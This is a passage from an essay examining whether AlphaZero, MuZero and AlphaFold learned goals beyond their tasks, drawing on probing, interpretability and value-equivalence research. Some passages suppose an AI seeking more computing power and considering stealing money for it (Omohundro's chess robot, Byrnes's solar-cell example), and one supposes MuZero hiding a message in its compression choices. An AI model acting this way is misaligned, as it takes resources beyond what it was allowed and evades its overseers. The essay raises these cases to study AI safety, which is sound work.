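To test whether the agent followed these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations to favour the long one. Edits to the third layer made the agent take the longer route in 98.8% of attempts and push a box along the longer route in 80.6%. With random edits of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

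Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, located such plans in a similar network. Its memory consists of 96 grids, or channels, each with one value per square. The researchers identified 59 channels that hold paths for the agent or the boxes. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%. When the researchers strengthened the connections that extend a path from one square to the next, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained on 10-by-10 boards.

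Reinforcement learning can therefore produce planning that nobody designed, even for a very small task, and a system may plan even if its makers gave it no search. But the plans in these agents are made of squares and directions. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and those they could interpret all represent paths, next moves or objects in the level.

### What the input allows

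Probes detect only what researchers have thought to look for, so they are a poor way to find out whether a chess network represents anything besides chess. Lin and colleagues used a method that needs no list of concepts in advance. They built a large dictionary of "features" for Leela's network, so that a few features at a time can approximate what each layer computes. They then worked out what individual features respond to.

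The listed features respond to pieces, squares, captures, threats and other tactics. One becomes active across the whole board when the network's forecast is above 0.8, and another when it is below −0.8, so the network represents how well the game is going. None of the listed features concerns anything outside the game, but the list is only a selection, and some features were hard to interpret. The team also identified features by the chess positions that activate them most, so it would have had trouble recognising a feature about anything other than chess.

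A stronger argument starts from the network's input. In Jenner and colleagues' experiments, Leela's input was 12 grids, one for each type of piece on each side, plus a few values for castling rights and similar details. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero's encoding of the board also draws only on the basic rules of the game.

Call the input X and the activations h(X). Let Z be some fact about the outside world that varies, such as whether an operator is about to switch off the machine. The mutual information between Z and X is the amount by which X reduces uncertainty about Z, measured in bits:

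I(Z; X) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z at the start, and H(Z | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. The network computes h(X) from X alone, so a person who already knows X learns nothing more about Z by looking at the activations. X and h(X) together therefore provide exactly I(Z; X). We can split this total into the part that the activations provide and the part that X adds to them:

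I(Z; X) = I(Z; h(X)) + I(Z; X | h(X))

The last term cannot be negative, so it follows that

I(Z; h(X)) ≤ I(Z; X)

This result is called the data-processing inequality. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied it to language models, showing that a model's activations cannot provide more information about a word's grammatical role than the original sentence does.

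Suppose the operator tosses a fair coin after each game to decide whether to switch off the machine. The uncertainty about the outcome, Z, is one bit. If the input X included a warning light that was right 90% of the time, I(Z; X) would be about 0.53 bits, and no layer could carry more information about Z than that. A chess program has no such light, and in self-play the same positions arise with the same frequency whatever the coin shows. I(Z; X) and I(Z; h(X)) are therefore both zero, and the best possible probe of a layer's activations h(X) would predict Z correctly half the time.

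The same holds for the price of electricity, the number of nearby computers and almost any other outside fact. There are small exceptions. For example, AlphaZero's earliest training games are close to random, so a position carries some information about how long training has been running. In a timed match, processor speed affects how many positions the search can examine, but the program does not feed that number to the network.

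McGrath and colleagues could read many concepts better from AlphaZero's activations than from its input, even though the activations cannot contain more information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) explains how this is possible with the example of an encrypted message, which contains a great deal of information about the sender's plans that a reader cannot use without decrypting it. Computation can therefore make information easier to use, but it cannot supply information that the input lacks, and a chess position contains no information about the power switch.

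This argument also avoids a weakness of probing. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a probe gives only a lower limit on the information in the activations, so when one probe fails, a better one might still succeed. The inequality gives an upper limit, so where that limit is zero, no probe can succeed.

### What the limit leaves open

The inequality applies to facts that vary, but networks can also store facts that stay the same. A language model can name the capital of France, even though the question doesn't contain the answer, because training stored the answer in its parameters. We therefore have to apply the same reasoning to training itself. The parameters of a self-play network come from the rules of the game, the designers' settings and random numbers. In a world with the same rules, settings and random numbers but no power switches, training would produce exactly the same network.

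A fixed pattern in the parameters could still resemble a desire for more computers, but only by accident. It would not track anything about real computers, so it probably would not count as representing them.

Within this limit, a chess network may also represent concepts about the game that nobody has probed for. Its input can carry information about how long the game has lasted and, in matches against people, how well the opponent is playing. A preference for long games would need no information from outside the board. The argument is therefore strong against goals about switches and processors, but it gives no reason to rule out strange goals that concern only chess.

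### A network trained on records of human games

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small language models on the written records of 16 million games that people played on Lichess. The models were trained only to predict the next character of a record. Karvonen did not give them the rules or a picture of the board, yet 99.8% of the larger model's moves were legal. Linear probes could read the contents of each square from that model's activations with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a random network.

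The model also represented the players' skill. A probe classified players as rated below 1,550 or above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a random network. Beginners and experts often play different moves in the same position, so estimating skill helps the model predict moves, which is what it was trained to do. In AlphaZero's self-play, both sides are the same program, so there is no difference in skill to detect.

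Karvonen then tested whether the model uses this information. He computed a "skill vector" by subtracting the average activations in 2,000 games by weaker players from those in 2,000 games by stronger players, then added the vector to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. The table shows how often the larger model beat Stockfish at its weakest setting.

| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
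|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

After random moves, the record looks like a game between weak players, and Karvonen suggests that the model continues it at that level. Adding the skill vector made the model win 2.6 times as often. The model could play better than it normally did in these games, but its objective was to predict moves, whether or not they were good.

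AlphaZero and Karvonen's model differ in both their objectives and their data, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more. The Leela networks for playing at odds are a better comparison with AlphaZero because they also train only for the result, but against imitations of human play. Their success suggests that they have learned which mistakes people tend to make, so changing the data was enough to teach them about people.

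Developers can also supply such a fact directly. Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players, takes a player's rating as an input. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised this rating from 700 to 2,500 without changing the network's parameters. The computation behind knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, moved an average of 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network.

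What a network represents therefore depends more on its data than on its task. If two networks learn to win at chess but only one trains against imitations of people, only that one can learn about human weaknesses. But even millions of human games contain almost no information about the computer that runs the network. A network that learned from them could have some basis for a goal about its opponents, but hardly any for a goal about its own power supply.

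## MuZero: a planner that learns its own model of the task

MuZero is a harder test than AlphaZero of whether narrow training has narrow results, because it had to learn the effects of its actions from experience. If such systems tend to learn more about their surroundings than the task requires, this should appear first in a system that builds its own model.

### What DeepMind left out

AlphaZero's tree search used the rules to find the position that follows a move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced all three uses of the rules with one learned model in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero still receives the legal moves for the position on the board, but not for the later positions in its search. Its network soon gives illegal moves very low probabilities, because they never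 occur in its training games.

The search can also continue past the end of a game. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) shows this in Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins. In one example, the search continued after Black had won, and White then completed a row too, but the value output still favoured Black. The developers had trained the model so that nothing after the end of a game changes the value. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, adds up its wins over all future games.

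MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without the rules. It also outscored the best earlier program on 42 of 57 Atari games.

### Three functions

MuZero's network consists of three functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns the observations o into a hidden state s⁰, a long list of numbers. In Atari games, the observations are the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action a, and outputs the next hidden state and a predicted reward r. The prediction function f outputs a policy p and a value v, much as AlphaZero's network does.

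To choose an action, MuZero applies h once and then looks ahead by applying g repeatedly. Suppose that it considers three actions in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The model predicts rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and f gives the last hidden state a value of 4. The search then scores the sequence as

r¹ + γr² + γ²r³ + γ³v³

The discount γ makes later points count for less. It is 0.997 in Atari games, so this sequence scores about 4.96. MuZero acts about 15 times a second in these games, so a point scored a minute later counts for 7% of an immediate point, and a point scored five minutes later for about a millionth. The values it learns therefore reflect only the next few minutes of play.

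### The loss

For each training step, the developers take a stretch of recorded play and compute the hidden state at its start. They then apply g five times, using the actions MuZero really took, and compare the predictions with what happened:

l = Σₖ [ lʳ(u_{t+k}, rᵏ) + lᵛ(z_{t+k}, vᵏ) + lᵖ(π_{t+k}, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the starting state and the five later steps. The first term measures the error in the predicted reward, where u is the actual reward. The value and policy terms have the same targets as in AlphaZero's loss, z and π, except that in Atari games z is the next n rewards plus the search's own estimate ν of what follows:

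z_t = u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + … + γⁿ⁻¹u_{t+n} + γⁿν_{t+n}

MuZero's training loss has no term that compares a hidden state with the real screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require the hidden state to match the true state of the game or to hold enough information to redraw the image.

### What the model may ignore

In the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*, David Silver, one of MuZero's developers, describes it as able to "build its own understanding of how the world works". The theory of value equivalence suggests a more modest description. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, write v_π(s) for the reward to expect from state s when following policy π, and ṽ_π(s) for the same quantity according to a model. The model is "proper value equivalent" for a set of policies if

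ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s)

for every state and every policy in the set. They prove that if this holds for all policies, the best policy according to the model is also the best in the real environment, however much the model leaves out. Under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper limit on a model's error in this sense, so reducing the loss pushes the model towards value equivalence.

For example, a game might have a character walk along a corridor to a coin. The coin is worth one point, and taking it ends the game. A lamp in the corner of the screen is red or green at random. If γ is 0.9, the best policy is worth 1 when the character is one step from the coin and 0.9 when it is two steps away, whatever the lamp's colour.

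One model might predict the lamp's color perfectly, another might always predict green, and a third might not represent the lamp. If all three predict the same rewards, policies and values, they have the same prediction error. A model whose value predictions depend on the lamp does worse. If it predicts 1.0 under a red lamp and 0.8 under a green one when the correct value is 0.9 for both, its average squared error is 0.01 instead of zero. Training therefore removes the lamp's influence on the predictions, although information about the lamp may remain in the hidden state.

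Now suppose that the coin gives a reward of 1 only when the lamp is green, and that the lamp changes colour at every step. If both colours are equally common when the character takes the coin, a model that ignores the lamp can at best predict a reward of 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. A model that tracks the lamp can reduce this error to zero. It can also plan better, because when the character is beside the coin under a red lamp, moving at once gives no reward, while waiting one step is worth 0.9. Training now pushes the network to represent the lamp, but only as far as it affects the score. If the lamp went through six colours in a fixed order and only green gave a reward, the model would need only to count the steps until green.

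The same reasoning would apply to a power switch. If the screen showed an operator's hand near a switch, and flipping the switch had lowered MuZero's score in training, a model that represented the hand would predict rewards better. MuZero's models are narrow because the scores of its games depend on very few things, and nothing in its algorithm favors narrow models.

A value-equivalent model can contain states that do not exist in the environment. If an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1, MuZero's g cannot produce both, because it always gives the same output for the same input. It can instead produce a single hidden state worth 0.5. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that deterministic models like this are enough for correct one-step values in random environments.

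They also studied models that draw the next state at random, and found that the usual loss is then lower for the wrong model than for the correct one. In this example, the correct model has an average squared error of 0.5, because its draw differs from the game's draw half the time. A model that always produces the imaginary state worth 0.5 has an error of 0.25.

### What the hidden states contain

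A network may learn more than value equivalence requires. To see what MuZero's hidden states contain, researchers have trained other networks, called decoders, to redraw the screen from those states.

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained a decoder to redraw the game screen from MuZero's hidden state, without letting the decoder influence MuZero. In a maze game, the hidden state for the current step contained the character's exact position, but the one predicted for five steps ahead did not. Guei and colleagues trained MuZero to help the decoder, but the redrawn Atari screens still lacked the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. In Go and Gomoku, the redrawn boards stayed accurate for several moves.

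The score displayed on Atari screens also blurred in the decoded images as the model looked further ahead. MuZero has little need of this display because it receives its reward separately. However, the ball in Breakout matters a great deal and was missing too, so the score may have blurred only because small, changing objects are hard to model. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that one probe cannot fairly judge both models built to forecast observations and models built to guide decisions. MuZero's hidden state may contain the information it needs about the ball in a form that a decoder cannot turn back into an image.

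Models that must predict the whole image can have the opposite fault. DreamerV3, another agent that learns a model, trains partly by reconstructing what it sees. In *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024), it controlled a simulated cheetah in front of a complicated but predictable background, and its model reproduced the background accurately but not the cheetah. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes a version that predicts rewards and values, among other things, instead of reconstructing the image. This version performs better when irrelevant videos fill the background. Two systems with the same task can therefore represent very different amounts of their surroundings, depending on what they are trained to predict.

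### Plans that MuZero would not normally choose

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence in practice. They trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. For many situations and sequences of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the reward in the real game.

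The predictions for the agents' own behaviour were almost perfect over short horizons, but the errors grew with every added step. The researchers also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four actions in the other tasks. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the worse its model predicted the reward. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

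These errors limit what planning can achieve. In one test, the search tried actions without guidance from the policy and evaluated positions by random play inside the model instead of by the value output. With the learned model, this search worked to some extent in the pole task, though much less well than with the real game's dynamics, and it failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. When the policy guided the search, planning improved on the policy alone in the pole and landing tasks but not in Breakout. The policy steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

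MuZero's model is therefore best understood as a model of the game as MuZero plays it. Search with this model is poorly suited to discovering an unusual route to reward, because the model has to predict the effects of actions that MuZero rarely takes. Exploration during training could still find such a route by chance, and the model would then learn from it.

The weakness is less serious in some games than in others. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go even when it searched for up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari games, more search stopped helping at about 100 simulations per move. Guei and colleagues attribute the success in Go partly to many of the prediction errors cancelling out, since some predictions are too high and others too low. But in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, thousands of simulations per move made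 their agents play worse.

### New levels and new rewards

Anand and colleagues tested MuZero on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. They trained it on 500 levels of each game and tested it on levels it had not seen, scoring it from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). MuZero averaged 0.50, compared with 0.36 for a similar agent with no model or planning. With a learned model but still no planning, that agent reached 0.45.

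MuZero did better still when it was also trained to predict more than reward, policy and value. Reconstructing the screen raised its average to 0.57, and predicting its own future hidden states raised it to 0.64. So reward alone taught MuZero too little even for its own task. Developers who want better play therefore have a reason to make a model represent more than the reward requires. We should not expect later systems to stay as narrow as MuZero just because their tasks are narrow.

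The team also changed the reward. In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as pushing or picking up an object. The researchers trained agents on 10 or 45 of these tasks and tested them on others, first without further training and then after 10 million more steps of practice.

| Agent | Number of training tasks | Success on training tasks | Success on new tasks | Success on new tasks after practice |
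|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 10 | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| No model or planning | 10 | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| MuZero | 45 | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| No model or planning | 45 | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |

Anand and colleagues suspect that MuZero's model gave too much weight to features that mattered in the training tasks. The agents also had to discover what the new reward was, so a low success rate does not prove that MuZero knew little about the arm or the objects. The success rates also don't show what the arm did when it failed. It might have skilfully pursued an old goal or moved aimlessly, which would imply very different things about how MuZero's goals generalise.

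### Compressing video for YouTube

MuZero has also controlled part of a real product. YouTube compresses videos with software called a codec, which sets how strongly to compress each frame. If it uses too much data on the early frames, the later ones have to look worse. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022), Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues trained a version of MuZero to control this setting for VP9, a codec that YouTube uses widely.

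The video-compression version of MuZero has one action, which is to pick a whole number from 0 to 255 for each frame. It receives statistics about the video, such as the amount of motion, but not the images themselves. It also receives the quality and size of the frames it has already compressed, the position and type of the next frame, the length of the video and the target size.

The reward compares each attempt with a running average of the system's earlier attempts at the same video and target size. Suppose the earlier attempts averaged 38.0 decibels in quality and met the target size. A new attempt then earns +1 if it reaches 38.2 decibels within the target. It earns −1 if it reaches only 37.9 decibels, or if it reaches 39 but exceeds the target size.

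On 3,062 test clips, MuZero needed an average of 4.72% less data than the codec's usual method for the same quality. A variant with a small extra incentive to save data needed 6.28% less. MuZero exceeded the target size in 20% of cases, compared with 64% for the usual method. The researchers turned off the tree search for these tests because it would have taken too long, so each number came directly from the network's policy.

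DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic. In *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go*, Kahn (2022) quotes a DeepMind researcher as saying that most of the site's videos already used the system. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) says the company later extended MuZero to deciding how to group frames and which ones to use as references for others.

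The system did behave in ways its developers had not intended. Kahn reports that in slideshows, MuZero often used more data for the transitions than for the still images, which are what viewers care about. YouTube's engineers corrected this with hand-written rules. The reward measured quality by pixel error, regardless of which frames matter to people. The test results also show a mismatch between the reward and what viewers perceive. MuZero's saving shrank from 4.72% to 0.53% when quality was measured by VMAF, which is meant to reflect viewers' perception.

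Mandhane and colleagues, DeepMind and Kahn report no behaviour directed at anything beyond compression, and it is hard to see what such behaviour could have been. The system's choices affect the outside world by changing the files that people download. In principle, it could hide a message in the numbers it chooses, at up to eight bits per frame. But it had no information about anyone who might read the message, and sending one could not have helped it earn a reward in training. If it had neglected compression for some other aim, its developers would have seen worse compression. This deployment is therefore good evidence that MuZero can do useful work without causing trouble outside its task, but weak evidence about what it would do with more options.

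### One reward or many goals

Systems with many goals may need much broader models. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate model of its environment if it performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals. The proof also shows how to recover this model from the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to random or partly hidden environments and to less general agents.

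These theorems concern the environment in which the agent pursues its goals, so an agent that could reach every possible position on a chessboard still wouldn't need to know anything about electricity. But they suggest that MuZero is narrow partly because it is trained on one score at a time, which lets its model ignore most of what happens. A model trained on a varied set of goals could safely ignore much less.

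Mandhane and colleagues trained the video system on more than its win-or-lose signal. They also trained it to predict the quality and size of the last frame and of the whole video, and found these extra predictions crucial. All of them concerned compression. If YouTube had rewarded the system for how long people kept watching, and had given it information about them, a model of viewers' habits would have improved its predictions. MuZero's model covers as much as its reward requires, which in board games, Atari games and video compression was a narrow range of things.

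## AlphaFold: a predictor with no actions to choose

Unlike AlphaZero and MuZero, AlphaFold makes predictions rather than choosing actions, so whether it has a goal is debatable. It still learned more about biology than its task seems to require, and its predictions have affected the training data of later systems.

### From sequence to structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and each position in the chain is called a residue. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Laboratories can read a protein's sequence for a few cents, but measuring its shape routinely takes months. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, held about 170,000 measured structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, according to Nielsen's *How is AI impacting science?* (2023).

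Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, explain how AlphaFold 2 gets from a sequence to a structure:

1. Standard search software finds related proteins in sequence databases and lines them up so that matching residues share a column. It also supplies a few known structures of related proteins, if there are any.
2. A stack of 48 network blocks, the Evoformer, processes two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The other has an entry for every pair of residues.
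3. The structure module treats each residue as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them into place.
4. The network runs several times on the same protein, each time with its previous output as an extra input. DeepMind calls this recycling.
5. The final output gives the position of every atom except hydrogen, and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each residue.

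Related sequences help because residues that touch tend to change together. Suppose residues 20 and 90 are far apart in the chain, but species with an unusual residue 20 usually have an unusual residue 90 as well. The two probably touch in the folded protein, where a change in one often needs a matching change in the other. AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences.

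The Evoformer's design also reflects the geometry of triangles. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and B is 6 ångströms from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 ångströms apart. The network therefore updates its information about each pair of residues using the other two sides of each triangle the pair forms with a third residue.

In the 2020 CASP test, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

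### Training on known answers

The main part of AlphaFold 2's training objective measures how far each atom is from its correct position:

L = average over i and k of min(d_max, |xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾|)

Here xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the predicted position of atom i as seen from residue k, and yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the measured position from the same viewpoint. The cap d_max limits the effect of badly misplaced atoms. With a cap of 10 ångströms, an error of 3 counts as 3 and an error of 40 counts as 10.

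Smaller terms in the loss reward the network for predicting distances between residues, producing plausible chemical bonds and filling in residues that DeepMind hid in the related sequences. Another term compares the confidence score with the accuracy the network achieved, so overconfidence increases the loss.

DeepMind first trained the network on structures released by April 2018. It then used a method called self-distillation, in which the trained network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences. DeepMind kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from them and 25% from measured structures. It also gave the new network less complete inputs, which made the old predictions harder to simply reproduce. The new network was considerably more accurate than the first.

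AlphaFold's training objective doesn't measure what happens after a prediction. A prediction that leads to a vaccine and one that nobody reads have the same loss if they are equally accurate.

Recycling gives AlphaFold a sequence of steps, but no outside information arrives between them, and no step commits it to anything in the world. To follow these steps, Jumper and colleagues trained an extra structure module for each Evoformer block. For one difficult coronavirus protein, the network rearranged parts of the structure through many layers before it settled on an answer. This resembles a search over shapes for a single protein, whereas AlphaZero's search compares moves by what would follow from them.

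### AlphaFold 3 and its successors

In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced the structure module with a diffusion model to predict how proteins fit together with other molecules. They added random noise to measured atom positions and trained the network to recover the originals. To make a prediction, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps. Training scores each step separately, so an early step gets no credit for making a later one easier.

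The new method tended to predict neat structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. DeepMind reduced this problem by adding an earlier AlphaFold model's predictions to the training data, because that model represented such parts as long, loose loops.

AlphaFold 3 can give different predictions from different random starting points. In its usual tests, DeepMind generated 25 candidates per target and used a fixed formula, based mainly on the model's confidence, to pick one. This selection is the closest AlphaFold 3 comes to choosing, and the formula has no term for the effects of the choice.

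Google DeepMind has since dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team, although Randolph reports that the prediction server and public database are still available. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company DeepMind launched, announced a successor in February 2026. The company says the new system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of a test with unfamiliar proteins and drugs, and also predicts how strongly a drug binds. In November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) said it was combining its prediction models with AI agents that reason about biological systems.

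### Does a predictor have a goal?

One answer is that AlphaFold has no goal. On this view, a goal guides a choice between actions according to their expected results. AlphaFold has no actions to compare and does not predict what people will do with its output. Listing it among the systems whose goals stayed narrow would then be a mistake, as it would be for a pocket calculator.

The other answer is that AlphaFold has a minimal disposition to predict structures accurately. It does so even for proteins that were not in its training data, and its internal search moves from a very poor initial structure towards a good one. This fits the loose sense of "goal" as an outcome that a system steers towards. The disposition has stayed narrow through more than 200 million predictions, as we would expect if narrow training produces narrow dispositions.

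The second answer is defensible, but it adds little evidence about the reach of goals. AlphaFold can output only coordinates and confidence scores, so a wider aim could appear only as changes in its predictions. Omohundro's argument also does not apply to AlphaFold, because that argument is about systems that choose actions by their expected results.

AlphaFold shows that a system can far surpass people at a hard scientific problem without making plans about the world. This is a good reason to reject the idea that every very capable system must be an agent, but a much weaker reason to expect a capable agent to have narrow goals.

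Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, warns against a related mistake in *Response to Blake Richards*. He thinks people often picture human-level AI as "a fancier version of GPT or AlphaFold". But if someone asked an AI as general as a competent person to fold proteins and it did not know how, it would download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold did not exist, it would read papers and textbooks and set about inventing it.

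In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI assigned to invent a better solar cell realises that it could work faster with more computing power. It considers renting some, notices that it needs money, and wonders about stealing it. The example resembles Omohundro's chess robot, but Byrnes's AI considers stealing because it can work out what would help with its task. AlphaFold can't do this, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a system with that ability would behave.

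Byrnes accepts that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of system. His warning does not prove that the general system would steal, since that depends on what else it cares about. The system he describes is closer to Isomorphic Labs' combination of agents and prediction models than to a more accurate AlphaFold, because the agents can use a predictor as a tool. Any wider goals in such a combination would more likely be in the agents than in the predictor.

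### Physics or pattern matching

If AlphaFold has a disposition to predict well, how far that disposition extends depends on what the network learned. A protein settles into a low-energy shape. AlphaFold might have learned something like the rules that determine this energy, or it might mostly recognise which known family a protein belongs to and adjust that family's shape.

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, found evidence that AlphaFold 2 has learned an energy function. They gave it many candidate structures of varying accuracy for a protein, supplying each one as if it were the known structure of a relative. They withheld the related sequences so that the network could not use correlated changes. Its confidence still closely tracked each candidate's accuracy. They conclude that AlphaFold can assess a structure's accuracy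 without evolutionary information, but needs that information to find the right region to search. Jumper and colleagues had proposed something similar because having more than about 100 related sequences brings little further gain.

Retraining OpenFold, an open-source copy of AlphaFold 2, produced evidence that the network does more than memorise known shapes. OpenFold performs almost as well as the original, averaging 73.8 out of 100 on 90 test targets in *OpenProteinSet*, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold 2. Nielsen describes how the OpenFold team retrained the network from scratch after removing 95% of the broad classes of protein shape from the training data. It then did about as well as the first AlphaFold, which had led the field in 2018. Training on only 1,000 randomly chosen structures gave a similar result, and 10,000 were enough to come close to the full OpenFold.

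Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, tested whether the steps by which prediction programs build a structure reveal anything about real folding. In a two-way classification of how proteins fold, AlphaFold 2's steps gave the right answer 61% of the time. This weak result is still compatible with a learned energy function, because a network could recognise a low-energy shape without imitating the route a real protein takes to it.

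Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *Match and Correct*, trained probes to read the distances between residues from each of OpenFold's 48 layers as it processed 552 proteins. The probes explained 50% of the variation in distance at the start and 83% by layer 18. That figure barely rose until layer 33, then reached 93% by the end. The distances also became more consistent with the triangle rule in two separate episodes. Khire and colleagues suggest that the network alternates between drawing on evolutionary information and correcting the geometry, which would make both accounts partly right. They have not yet shown that particular components cause the corrections.

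### Proteins altered to break the prediction

Tests on deliberately altered proteins give stronger evidence that these models haven't learned physics. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on CDK2, a human protein that binds the small molecule ATP. They changed the 11 residues that hold ATP in place, then used each model to predict where ATP would go. As a check, they ran physics simulations of the altered proteins.

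| Change to the 11 residues | Chance that ATP stays bound in simulation | The four models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the pocket |
| Smallest amino acid at every position | 42% | ATP still in the pocket |
| Bulky, water-repelling amino acid at every position | 0% | ATP in the pocket or shifted but still drawn to it |
| Amino acids with very different properties | 0% | ATP still in the pocket |

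The second row is weak evidence against the models, because the simulation also kept ATP bound for much of the time. The last two rows show clear failures, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 proteins, using all three kinds of change. Where AlphaFold 3 had originally placed the small molecule correctly, it kept the same placement more than half the time after each kind of change.

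Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, replaced between 5% and 70% of the residues in 200 proteins, choosing replacements that should do the most damage. For single-chain proteins, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold with 40% of the residues replaced. With 20% replaced, its average confidence was 0.62, above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a reliable prediction.

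Feldman and colleagues compared each new prediction with AlphaFold's original one because nobody had measured the altered proteins, some of which might really keep their shape. But the team also tested 15 proteins that can switch between folds, altering regions that experiments had linked to the switch, and AlphaFold 3's predictions still barely changed. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) describes a similar limit in a retrained version of AlphaFold 2, which found 57% of the alternative shapes that researchers had left out of its training data but consistently failed on proteins that switch folds.

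The likely cause is the related sequences. Masters and colleagues point out that after a few changes to a protein, a database search will probably return the same relatives, so most of the network's input stays the same. When Feldman and colleagues replaced between 20% and 40% of the residues, the predictions of ESMFold, which does not use related sequences as input, changed much more. This fits the explanation, although ESMFold differs from AlphaFold in other ways.

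These results do not rule out the energy function that Roney and Ovchinnikov describe. Roney and Ovchinnikov tested AlphaFold 2 without related sequences, while the altered proteins were tested with a full set of them. AlphaFold may have learned to score the plausibility of shapes well, but in a way that strong evolutionary evidence can override.

AlphaFold reliably predicts structures only for proteins like those that evolution produced. Bad predictions are enough to explain its failures on other proteins, as they are for KataGo's losses to its attackers, so we don't need to suppose that either system has a second aim. But this is another case in which we could not have predicted from the objective alone how the trained system would behave in unfamiliar situations.

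### What predictors learn about evolution

AlphaFold's stated task is to predict protein shapes, but its training also taught it about evolution. To fill in hidden residues in related sequences, it had to learn which changes persist through evolution at each position and which occur together. Jumper and colleagues did not program these relationships into the network. Nielsen compares this part of the training to training a language model, with amino acids in place of words.

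The same reasoning applies to genome models, which learn to predict letters of DNA. Different groups of organisms have different patterns in their DNA, so a network can predict better if it can tell which group a stretch of DNA comes from. Karvonen's chess model learned about players' skill for a similar reason.

AlphaFold may also have learned something about the laboratories that produced its training data. Jumper and colleagues write that training leads it to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. Some proteins fold only around another molecule, such as the iron-containing haem in blood, and AlphaFold often gets their shape right even when its input doesn't include that molecule. The data bank contains what scientists chose to study and managed to measure, so a good predictor of its contents will partly reflect their choices.

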